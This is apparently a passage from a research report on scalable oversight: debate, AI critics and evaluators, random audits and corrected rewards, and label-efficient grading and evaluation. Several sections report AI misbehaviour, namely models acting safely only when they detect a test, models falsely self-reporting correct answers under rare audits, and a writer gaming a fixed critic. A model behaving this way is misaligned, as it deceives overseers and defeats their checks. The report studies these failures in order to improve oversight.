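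Honest provers can lose too, because an estimator can give low probabilities to many true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. If the probability of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, the probability that the main conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Fifty of the 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 200/50, or 4. If the conclusion needed all 300 claims to be true, ρ would be 300.

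The stability requirement affects how many correct arguments can win. The estimator can still defeat an unstable argument that is false, but it may also defeat one that is true. For example, a working database could be rejected because the argument for it depends on every function being right. The prover can make the argument more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest using machine-checked proofs for exact claims and debate for less exact ones.

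Training can still take many debates. The difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level of decomposition. With ρ at 4 and five levels, training needs on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates before the difference becomes noticeable. With ρ at 10, it needs about 100,000. The computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of claims in each split, so splits have to be small.

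The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a single verdict may still be wrong. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Three of the authors later found and corrected it. The paper contains no experiments with language models, so it is unknown how often real arguments about software or research are stable enough.

### One AI and random checks

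In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether a developer can count on having two equally capable debaters, one of whom is truthful. They replace the debate with a single AI that has to prove its answer to a checker. This method cannot work for every task that depends on human judgement, because if one wrong judgement among thousands can change the answer, the checker has to verify them all.

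The method works when a small share of wrong judgments wouldn't change the answer. Suppose a literature review depends on 10,000 judgments about studies, and its conclusion changes only if more than 1% of them are wrong. If more than 1% are wrong, a person who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The full method must also establish that the AI asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly, and it uses cryptographic techniques to do so.

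Chen and colleagues note that developers can make some tasks more tolerant of errors by asking several people or rephrasing questions. But a majority vote won't remove errors that all the raters share. The method also suits a literature review better than a database, where one bad line can lose a customer's data.

### Trials with human and AI judges

Experiments on debate have given more modest results than the theory might suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 2023 and 2024 studies by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues as early evidence that debate can help judges on standard sets of questions. Most such studies used language models as both debaters and judges.

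A 2025 study of scaling laws for oversight compared four games in which a weaker system supervised a stronger one. It measured the difference in ability with Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), oversight succeeded most often in debate for the same difference in ratings, but success declined in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. Good results with slightly stronger debaters are therefore a poor guide to results with much stronger ones.

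The 2026 paper examines debate as a source of rewards. A weak judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, and decides whether the answer deserves a reward. The experiment compares the judge's decisions with no help, after one adviser has argued a side, and after a debate. Debate helped, as the paper's title indicates. This setup is closer to what a developer needs than a quiz in which debaters defend two prepared answers.

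*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a trial with human judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to understand. The researchers recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand to avoid crediting debate with knowledge the judges already had. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. On related topics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

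Debate helped the judges, but they were still wrong 42% of the time afterwards, so their labels would be stronger than a grader's only if the grader were very poor. Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Weak judges may do better if the two AI advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but reduced those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. An agreed answer may be easier to follow than two clever opposing arguments, but it doesn't protect the judge if both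 advisers make the same mistake.

### A critic that has to be right

A critic is more useful if something outside the debate checks its claims. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write short biographies while a second model looked for errors. The critic picked out one fact as a likely error, and a program checked it against Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic got a reward of 1 and the writer got 0. If it was right, the rewards were reversed.

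The method relies on the fact that a text meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If the critic finds that requirement, a single check can replace dozens. The table compares the method with one that checked every fact, using the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Length of biography | Checks, every fact | Checks, critic's choice | Factual score, every fact | Factual score, critic's choice |
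|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sentences | 168,735 | 38,400 | 0.786 | 0.796 |
| Eight sentences | 438,949 | 76,800 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The saving grew with text length, from 4.4 to 5.7 times fewer checks. If a person needed five minutes per check and earned $100 an hour, the eight-sentence run would have cost about $640,000 instead of $3.7 million. On programming tasks, where the critic proposed test cases, training used 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million and gave slightly better average results.

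Wu and colleagues also replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones. The writer's factual score fell to 0.607, just below the 0.619 it had before training. Without reliable verdicts, competition between the two models provided no useful signal.

Another variation kept the critic fixed during training. The writer soon learned to exploit it, partly by stating fewer facts. The writer's score reached 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached with a learning critic, but it gave 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. On programming tasks, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in a few rounds. A developer who measures a critic's accuracy only before training will therefore tend to overestimate how many errors it catches later.

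### AI evaluators for whole programs

Some AI evaluators do the entire review themselves. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team had AI agents evaluate complete programs that other models had written from a description. The evaluator turned the description into a checklist, inspected and ran the code, and gave an overall score. The team compared these scores with the results of each original project's test suite, on 104 tasks with up to four programs each.

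The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the program with the highest test score 70.4% of the time. Its Kendall's τ was 0.579. This is an average over all pairs of programs with different test scores, where a pair counts as +1 if the evaluator ranks it in the same order as the test scores, −1 if it reverses the order and 0 if it ranks the two as tied. Without ties, a τ of 0.579 would mean that the evaluator ordered about 79% of pairs correctly.

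The evaluator was less reliable at deciding whether a program was good enough. Programs that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 or higher, which counted as a pass, had an average test score of only 0.615, so many of them had serious faults. A developer could use such an evaluator to choose the better of two databases, but a pass is weak evidence that a database works.

An earlier evaluator, based on a Qwen model, often read the code without running it. Sometimes it repaired a fault before grading the program, or explained away a failed test. Better instructions raised the rate at which it picked the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a still longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

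The team then used an evaluator to select training data. A model trained on 9,139 randomly chosen examples scored 21.61 on a programming benchmark, and one trained on the same number of selected examples scored 23.52. Training on all 19,050 available examples, with no evaluator, gave a score of 24.75. The benefit of selection is also uncertain, because the score during that last run fell from 23.14 to 21.15 between two saved versions before rising again, and that drop was about as large as the gain from selection.

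### AI evaluators for long recordings

For work on a computer screen, the evaluator has to judge a recording of clicks and screenshots. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) built a test from 166 hours of such recordings. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. An evaluator should reject a recording shown with the other instruction from its pair, even though the work looks complete. In one case, the instruction asked for a triangle in a logo, but the recording showed a pentagon, which the annotator then coloured and exported as requested.

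The table shows results on the harder part of the test for two models, each used in two ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

| Model | How it saw the recording | Valid work accepted | Invalid work rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opened what it chose | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Opened what it chose | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
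| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Letting the evaluator choose what to inspect helped one model and hurt the other. GPT-5.5's result in the first row was the best of any evaluator. All the evaluators had trouble recognising unwanted side effects, such as an unrequested message to an entire company. GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and correctly named the problem in 24% of cases with such side effects, compared with 78% of cases where the main task failed outright.

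GPT-5.5's verdicts cost about 40 cents each. Each recording took 7.15 hours of human work, including 3.15 hours of review, which would cost $315 at $100 an hour. If 100 of 1,000 runs had failed, an evaluator with GPT-5.5's accuracy would flag 90 of the failures and about 254 valid runs. Having humans review only the flagged runs would cost roughly $108,000, compared with $315,000 for reviewing all 1,000, but would miss ten failures. Natural failures may be easier or harder to spot than these swapped instructions, so the saving could differ.

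Rosset and colleagues built a more cautious evaluator for agents that use websites. It writes its criteria before seeing what the agent did, so it can't tailor them to the result. It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and checks separately for side effects. It wrongly approved 1% of failed runs in one human-labelled set and 8% in another, whereas an older evaluator approved 45% and 60%. It also rejected about a third of the successful runs, so an agent trained on its verdicts would often lose reward for good work.

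The evaluator agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether the agent had succeeded, κ was 0.58 between the evaluator and the human verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.57 between individual people. Even with this level of agreement, the evaluator may still be wrong where people are wrong.

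When the annotators saw the evaluator's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues explain that the evaluator had found failures the annotators missed. But a persuasive evaluator could also change people's minds when it is wrong. To tell whether the changes were correct, a developer needs some runs whose outcome is known independently of the evaluator and the annotators.

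### Whether the need for trusted labels goes away

Critics can object that each of these schemes must be validated against trusted labels before anyone should rely on it. The Qwen team needed test suites to measure its evaluators, and Rosset and colleagues needed human verdicts to choose between versions of theirs. On this view, debate and AI evaluators can reduce how much ground truth a developer needs, but they are not a source of it.

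The theory of debate largely supports this objection. The 2023 theorem takes people's judgments of single steps as given and shows how to reach the conclusion careful people would reach if they checked everything. If people misjudge a certain kind of step, even a perfect debate will reproduce their mistake. Wu and colleagues' experiment with random verdicts is also evidence for the objection.

The schemes are just as useful despite the objection, because the trusted labels can be a fixed cost. Suppose an evaluator is wrong about 10% of the time. Measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 trusted labels, or $58,000 at $150 each. If the evaluator then labels 100,000 episodes at 40 cents each, the total is about $98,000, or just under a dollar per label. Expert review of the same episodes would cost $15 million. An AI can also point out evidence that the experts overlooked,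 so the assisted verdict may be more accurate than the labels used to test it.

The savings shrink when a developer needs assurance about rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that an evaluator misses fewer than 1% of failures, the developer has to test it on about 300 known failures, and it has to catch them all. If 2% of episodes fail, experts would have to review about 15,000 episodes to find that many, at a cost of $2.25 million. Planted faults are cheaper but may be easier to catch than natural ones. The developer also has to repeat the test as training changes the agent.

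### Testing on questions that experts can answer

Researchers can test a scheme before relying on it by using tasks whose answers experts already know. Non-experts attempt the tasks with the help of debate or an AI assistant, and researchers compare their verdicts with the experts'. This is called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2022 question-answering experiments that tested whether an AI could help non-experts approximate expert judgement in this way.

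Sandwiching partly answers the objection. The experts label only the test questions, and if the scheme works on many kinds of question, a developer has some reason to trust it on similar questions that no expert has seen. The experts can also look for the conditions under which it fails, for example by instructing one debater to hide a flaw and measuring how often that debater misleads the judge.

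The test becomes less informative as the AI overtakes the experts, because nobody can then tell whether the judge reached the right answer. The developer has to extrapolate from easier tasks, which calls for caution because oversight worked less well in the 2025 scaling results as the difference in ability grew. Some problems may also appear only with stronger debaters. For example, a model that can't yet construct an obfuscated argument will pass every test for one. Developers can use theorems such as those for prover-estimator debate to learn which conditions matter, but someone still has to check whether a real argument about a new database design meets them.

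For some tasks, experts' judgements are a poor standard even before AI overtakes the experts. In Si and colleagues' study, experts' ratings of research ideas barely predicted how the finished projects would score. A debate that led non-experts to the same ratings would pass a sandwiching test but still be a poor guide to which six-month plan will succeed. A better test would compare the debate verdicts with the results of finished projects. Si and colleagues' small projects cost $2,900 each, so 385 of them would cost about $1.1 million, and six-month projects would cost far more. Using past projects would be cheaper, but the test would be valid only if the debaters had not already read the results.

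## Training with a small number of strong labels

Expert audits, finished research projects and careful debates cost too much to use on every training episode. A developer who can afford them for only a few episodes has to decide which episodes to label and how to use the labels. A few hundred labels are often enough to measure an agent's performance, but training it usually takes thousands.

### Random audits

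"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" posed the problem of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a few true rewards. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, has written blog posts on this problem, and he called his method for choosing which episodes to label counterfactual oversight. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Arbital's copy of one of the posts, explains that the developer waits until the system has made its decisions, then picks a random subset of cases to label.

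The timing matters because an agent that knows which databases an expert will inspect can take care over those and neglect the rest. If a random draw selects the episodes to audit after the agent has finished, the agent cannot treat them differently. The audited episodes will then resemble the others on average, so good results on them are evidence of good results on the others. Christiano expects a less strict method to be enough for most systems. He values this one mainly because it suggests that a shortage of labels need not rule out this kind of training for very capable systems.

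Predictable audits can teach an agent to behave well only under inspection. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes 2026 experiments in which researchers gave models harmful and harmless prompts written in different styles. The models learned to use the style to tell whether they were in a test, and they behaved safely in tests and unsafely elsewhere.

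In *human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano imagines a system that always acts on its prediction of what a person would say if consulted. Each time it needs the person's judgement, it also tosses a biased coin, which might come up heads 0.001% of the time. On heads, the person studies the case and gives a verdict, possibly long after the system has acted.

The training run priced earlier, with 9.8 million outputs, would need about 98 audits at this rate, which would cost about $15,000 at $150 each. Auditing 1% of the outputs would cost $14.7 million. Whether 98 audits are enough depends on how well the system can predict the verdicts. Christiano points out that someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without seeing any labelled examples. A weaker system may need to consult people regularly. He also thinks the audit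 rate can't fall to zero, partly because people who never review anything forget how to do it.

Early evidence suggests that labelling a small share of an agent's behaviour can be enough to train it on simple tasks. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Non-experts compared pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour, giving feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. But most people can judge such a clip at a glance, while judging a database or a research plan takes much longer.

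Random audits also guarantee only good average behaviour, which is not enough when a single unaudited action could permanently destroy a customer's data.

### Adding audits to the reward

Christiano's imagined system learns to predict the labels. A developer can instead put the audit results straight into the reward:

corrected reward = G + (A/p) × (S − G)

G is the grader's score, S is the strong label, and p is the probability of an audit. A is 1 if the episode is audited and 0 otherwise. Most episodes are not audited, so they keep the grader's score.

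Suppose the grader passes a hollow database, which makes G equal to 1 and S equal to 0, and p is 1%. Without an audit, the reward is 1. With an audit, it is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01 = −99. The average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0

which is the strong label. This works for any grader, however poor, because A/p averages 1 and the correction therefore averages S − G.

The disadvantage is noise. For a single episode, the variance that the audit adds is

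(S − G)² × (1 − p)/p

This is zero where the grader and the strong label agree, and roughly 1/p where they disagree. The table again assumes that the grader is wrong on 2% of episodes, and it treats the strong label as correct.

| Audit probability | Cost of audits per 1,000 episodes | Reward for an audited hollow database | Added variance for that database | Added variance averaged over all episodes |
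|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15,000 | −9 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1% | $1,500 | −99 | 99 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | $150 | −999 | 999 | 19.98 |

Without audits, a pass-or-fail reward has a variance of at most 0.25. If half of the databases work, auditing 1% of them raises the variance from 0.25 to 2.23, so the developer needs about nine times as many episodes to estimate the average reward with the same precision.

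The grader is still worth keeping. If a developer ignored it and gave a reward of S/p on audited episodes and 0 on all others, the variance would be about 50. The corrected reward is less noisy because it uses the audits only to add the difference between the grader's score and the strong label.

Common training algorithms can undo the correction. GRPO, for example, divides rewards by their spread within a group of attempts at the same task. In a group of eight where seven databases score 1 and an audited one scores −99, the audited score becomes about −2.6, while an ordinary failure in a group with six passes and two failures becomes about −1.7. An audit that should cancel 99 mistaken rewards would count only about 1.5 times as much as an ordinary failure. Leaving out the division avoids this, but a single audit can then change the model a great deal.

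The corrected reward also equals the strong label on average, including the label's mistakes. If the reviewer doing the audits made more mistakes than the grader, the audits would make the average reward less accurate.

### Whether rare audits deter cheating

For an agent that tries to maximise its average reward, cheating does not pay if

p × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose honestly built databases pass 75% of the time and a cheat always passes, so cheating raises the average reward by 0.25. If p, the chance of detecting a cheat, is 1%, the penalty must exceed 25 to outweigh that gain. A developer who only changes the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 0 imposes a penalty of 1, and cheating still earns 0.99 on average. The corrected reward imposes a penalty of 1/p, or 100, which lowers that average to 0.

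Audits deter cheating less if the expert misses some of it. If the expert recognises half of it, a cheat earns 0.5 on average under the corrected reward. That is still less than honest work earns when it passes 75% of the time. But on a harder job, where honest work passes only 30% of the time, cheating again earns more. The developer could raise the penalty, but each false alarm would then take more reward away from an honest attempt.

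The condition describes an agent that already has information about the odds of an audit. An agent in training may have none and change only in response to the rewards it receives. If it cheats in 2% of episodes and the developer audits 1%, an audit catches cheating in one episode out of 5,000. For every cheat that an expert catches, about 99 others earn the full reward. The penalty offsets these rewards in the long run, but the agent may learn to cheat routinely before it receives the first penalty.

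In an IBM Research experiment, models played a game called Audited Self-Grading, in which they produced answers and reported whether those answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to report that their answers were correct whether or not they were. They came across this strategy by chance and used it more after it was rewarded. IBM Research's account does not give the audit rate or the penalty, so readers cannot tell from it how many audits would have prevented the dishonesty.

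The team also found that a model that had learned one exploit could often transfer it to new tasks or discover other exploits faster. Training a second model on a cheating model's output made the second model cheat more. A developer who starts with few audits and plans to add more when cheating appears may therefore find that it has already spread. Auditing heavily at the start of training and less often later would be safer.

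### Teaching the labels to a grader

The noise comes from applying each label to only one episode. If the developer trains the grader on the labels instead, every episode gets a score that reflects them. For example, *MemReward* (2026) predicts rewards for 80% of a model's attempts from labels on the other 20%, using links between similar questions. These rewards are much less noisy, but they no longer match the strong labels on average if the predictions are wrong.

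*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) expresses the risk in an equation:

true average result = average predicted reward + average error of the prediction

The error is the real result minus the prediction, or S − G. Training raises the predicted reward without accounting for this error, so the agent can over-optimise as it moves towards proposals unlike any in the predictor's records. The paper's remedy is to occasionally run some of the highest-rated proposals and add the real outcomes to the records.

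Running only the highest-rated proposals spends money where over-optimisation is most likely, but the developer learns little about good proposals that the predictor underrates. A random sample would include some of those.

### Ye and Benton's experiments

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured how many expert labels this approach can save on two tasks that have no tests. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read an AI alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment, which had to fit into about a week. The second task is a smaller version of the six-month research plan.

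Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on the plans. The stand-in wrote a detailed critique of each piece and scored it out of 100. The training grader was a copy of the model in training, so it was much weaker than the stand-in.

1. Train the writer on the grader's scores.
2. Check regularly whether the expert's scores are still rising, and stop if they have begun to fall.
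3. Ask the expert to critique a fresh batch of the writer's current work.
4. Use the critiques to update the grader, then resume training.

Stopping in time matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. They measured success by how much of the possible improvement the writer achieved:

gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (score after training directly on the expert − starting score)

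The expert gave all three scores. Training directly on the expert's verdicts raised scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans, but required on the order of 100,000 verdicts.

| How the grader used the expert's feedback | Stories, gap recovered | Stories, expert labels | Plans, gap recovered | Plans, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | — | 39% | — |
| New grading instructions | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
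| Retraining on smaller batches | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Retraining on the largest batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | — |

Rewriting the grader's instructions helped with the stories, but for the plans the new instructions were no better than the original ones. Retraining the grader worked much better. The retrained graders were also robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

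Even with these savings, the labels are expensive. For the stories, a 50-fold saving left about 3,000 labels to collect, so a 20-fold saving would leave about 7,500. If a human expert spent 15 minutes on each critique at $100 an hour, 7,500 labels would cost about $190,000, compared with $3.75 million for training directly on the expert's labels. At $150 each, the price of a longer audit, they would cost $1.1 million.

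A much smaller batch might have made the grader worse. When Ye and Benton retrained the story grader on a small number of critiques, its agreement with the expert fell. The grader improved only when they used more data and made repeated passes over it. They therefore recommend a first batch of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 critiques.

### Which labels helped

Fresh labels made a clear difference. Ye and Benton used the grader from each successive round of the story task to train a new writer from scratch. The second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gap. The first-round grader did not, because it was trained only on the untrained model's stories and had not learned to judge the kind of story that training produces.

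The expert's written comments also helped. A grader trained only on the numerical scores started to mislead the writer within 200 training steps of every update, even when it was trained on as much data as the largest batches. Graders trained on the comments alone did as well as those trained on both. A reviewer who has already spent an hour on a database should therefore write down what was wrong with it, since this adds little to the cost of the label.

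Ye and Benton found that two methods of choosing which pieces to label brought the grader no closer to the expert than random selection did. One method chose the pieces on which the grader's own repeated scores varied most, and the other chose those on which it disagreed most with the expert. They selected from only about 100 pieces and tested only graders that learned from a handful of examples in their instructions, so careful selection might still help when retraining a grader on thousands of examples.

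It might also save money to predict from a few labels whether a grader is good enough before paying for a training run. In theory, training on a grader raises the expert's scores if the grader's scores correlate with them across attempts at the same task. But measuring this correlation well took about 1,000 labels. The theory also usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling.

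The largest uncertainty is whether the results would hold for human experts. Claude Opus can write thousands of critiques in a consistent style, and its scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 or 5 points. Its judgements may also be easier for another language model to learn than a person's. Ye and Benton acknowledge that using Opus in place of human experts is a simplification. They also ran each method only once or twice.

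The results for the plans also measure an opinion, because nobody ran the experiments that Claude Haiku proposed. A grader that imitated human experts perfectly could still predict finished results as poorly as the experts in Si and colleagues' study did. Ye and Benton show that a few thousand labels can replace many more of the same kind, but this is useful only if the labels are good.

### A few episodes that separate two goals

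An older experiment suggests that a small share of unusual episodes can change what an agent learns to pursue. The coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier ran to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In 2022, the researchers trained more agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. The more often the coin moved, the less often the agents ran past it to the end of the level.

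*coinrun videos*, a page of recordings from the same project, describes another version in which the coin's position varied during training, but only within the last fifth of the level. The agent learned to collect the coin and still did so when the researchers later placed it anywhere in the level.

Moving the coin creates decorrelated episodes, because running to the end no longer guarantees the reward. The game already records whether the agent touched the coin, so these episodes need no extra labeling. In a small share of the database tasks, a developer could similarly add queries that combine features. Training on such cases can correct a fixed habit, but the regress argument implies that it can't correct a desire for whatever the grader rewards.

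### A cheap copy of an expensive judge

The labels for training a grader can come from an expensive AI system instead of a person. In *Features as Rewards*, a team tried to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B model. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. It also judged Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. The team trained probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's internal activity, then used the probes as the reward.

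In the earlier cost comparison, computing rewards this way was about 90 times cheaper than querying Gemini every time. That comparison excludes the fixed cost of the labels used to train the probes, which matters less in longer training runs.

False claims fell by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from Gemma learning to make fewer of them unprompted. The rest depended on a system that flagged doubtful claims during use and asked Gemma to reconsider them. The probes also picked better corrections than Gemma's own scores did, by nearly 15 points when choosing among 256 attempts. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained information that its stated scores did not reflect.

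An agent might learn to evade such probes. To make this harder, the team ran them on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the activity that the probes measured. They found no sign that Gemma had learned to evade the probes, but could not rule out that it would with longer training. They also evaluated the result with much the same Gemini system that they had used to label the training data. Any mistake that Gemini made consistently would therefore not show up in the 58%, except where the team's manual checks caught it.

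The method needs a reliable but expensive judge. A web search can settle whether a historical date is right, but no comparable judge exists for the six-month research plan, so probes for that task would have to learn from experts' opinions or a few finished projects. The team suggests using the cheaper probes where they are confident and the expensive judge elsewhere, a compromise that could also work with human experts.

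### Measuring instead of training

A developer who only wants to estimate how often the agent succeeds needs far fewer labels, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of labels, even if the agent completes millions of episodes. But the developer cannot tell from this average which databases are hollow, and so cannot use it to correct their rewards.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few strong labels with many cheap scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings judged by language models. The simplest estimate is

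success rate = average grader score on many episodes + average of (S − G) on a few audited ones

Suppose the grader scores 10,000 databases and passes 80% of them. An expert audits another 400, chosen at random, and finds that the grader wrongly passed 24 and wrongly failed 4. The average of S − G is (4 − 24)/400, or −5 percentage points. The estimated success rate is 80% − 5% = 75%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

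Without the grader's scores, the estimate would still be 75% (300 sound databases out of 400 audited), but its margin would be 4.2 points. Reducing that margin to 2.7 points would take about 1,000 audits, so using the grader saves about 600 audits, or $90,000 at $150 each. This works because the grader agrees with the expert on 93% of the databases, which leaves much less variation for the audits to measure.

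Neither the agent nor the grader should be trained on the audited databases. A grader trained on these 400 labels will probably match them better than it would match labels for other episodes, which would make the correction too small.

### How many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of strong labels needed by more than half.

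A simple case shows where the limit comes from. With plenty of cheap scores, the share of labels that a pass-or-fail grader can save is r², where r is the correlation between its verdicts and the strong labels. Suppose the agent succeeds on a share a of its tasks, where a is more than one half, and the grader is right about a share a of the agent's work. The correlation is highest if all the grader's mistakes consist of failing sound work. In that case,

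r² = (2a − 1)/(2a)

If a is 75%, the saving is one third. If a is 90%, it is 44%, so 556 labels are enough where 1,000 would otherwise be needed. As a approaches 100%, the saving approaches but never reaches one half. A very good agent has few failures, and a grader that makes as many errors as there are failures is of limited help in counting them.

The 60% saving in the worked example is consistent with this rule, because that grader was right 93% of the time while the agent succeeded only 75% of the time. Developers will have more trouble with their strongest models, since they may not have a more accurate judge. They can still improve the judge by giving it hidden tests or more time, because the limit depends on the judge's accuracy rather than on which model it uses.

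### Old labels and new audits

It would be cheaper still to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its scores for every later agent. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a paper accepted for a 2027 conference, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee explain that this correction can fail because a judge may make more mistakes on some kinds of work than on others, and a new agent may produce more of the difficult kinds. They cite an earlier analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of web tasks, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

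The simulations sorted runs into 48 types by length, kind of task and use of tools. They then compared corrections based on older labels with fresh audits of a random 12% of the new agent's runs.

| Source of the correction | Average error in the estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 600 older labels | 18.8 percentage points |
| 4,800 older labels | 7.7 percentage points |
| Random audit of 12% of new runs | 1.8 to 2.0 percentage points |

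With 600 older labels, only about a fifth of the new agent's runs were of types with enough labeled examples to measure the judge's accuracy. The random audit avoided this problem because it sampled the new runs directly. Ameur and colleagues averaged the corrected reward above, using a fitted prediction instead of the grader's score. They prove that this estimate is right on average even if the prediction is poor, as long as runs are chosen for audit at random with known probabilities and the labels are correct.

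The comparison does not show that the audit needed fewer labels, because Ameur and colleagues do not report how many runs they simulated. Labelling 12% of runs would take 1,200 labels for 10,000 runs and 12,000 for 100,000. The size of the advantage may also differ for real agents, since the data were simulated.

Auditing some kinds of run more often than others brought little further gain. The ideal plan audits most where the outcome is hardest to predict, but in another of the simulations, auditing every run with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% higher. Like Ye and Benton's result, this suggests that a developer should first make sure the audits are fresh and random, and only then try to choose the most informative runs.

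Checking results repeatedly can also mislead a developer. If someone recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every episode and stops when the answer looks good, the interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. When Ameur and colleagues checked such intervals repeatedly over 3,000 episodes, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of trials. A wider interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee assumes that the agent stays the same, so a developer who audits during training cannot pool last month's labels with this month's.

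## How cost and availability change with the length of the task

Many proposals for supervising AI depend on work being easier to check than to do. Factoring is the usual example. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number is impractical, but a laptop can check two proposed factors in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. If all work were like this, strong labels would stay cheap no matter how long the task.

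Four features make the example easy to check. A short piece of evidence is conclusive, the checker knows exactly what counts as success, there are no interactions between parts that could conceal a fault, and nobody has to repeat the search. Longer and more open-ended tasks tend to lack these features.

### When checking is easier than doing

A certificate is evidence that anyone can check quickly and that settles whether the work succeeded. Two factors of a number are a certificate, and so is a complete Lean proof or a key that opens a lock. Failure often has a certificate even when success does not. One query that returns the wrong rows shows that a database is faulty, but no check that short can show that it is free of faults, because every possible query would have to work. A reviewer can therefore reject a bad database at the first serious fault, but has to search for a long time before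 passing a good one.

A certificate is useful only if people agree on what it should certify, and they often don't, even for short tasks. *Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites OpenAI's review of a sample of SWE-bench software repair tasks. Annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks because the problem statement was underspecified, and 61.1% because the tests might reject a valid solution.

Some faults appear only when features are combined, so the work of checking a program grows faster than the work of writing it. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs that might interfere, and one with 100 features has 4,950. The larger program might take ten times as long to write, but it has 110 times as many pairs. Most pairs never interact, so a good tester can skip them, but must first work out which ones matter. This explanation fits SpecBench's finding that the gap between visible and hidden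 test results widens in longer programs.

Finally, the checker may have to redo the work. In GDPval, an expert took about a quarter as long to grade a piece of professional work as a professional took to produce it. In research, checking an idea can take far longer than having it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes generating about ten ideas from each starting paper to get one that succeeded, and having to run experiments to find it.

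Missing records also force a checker to repeat work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### Length and openness

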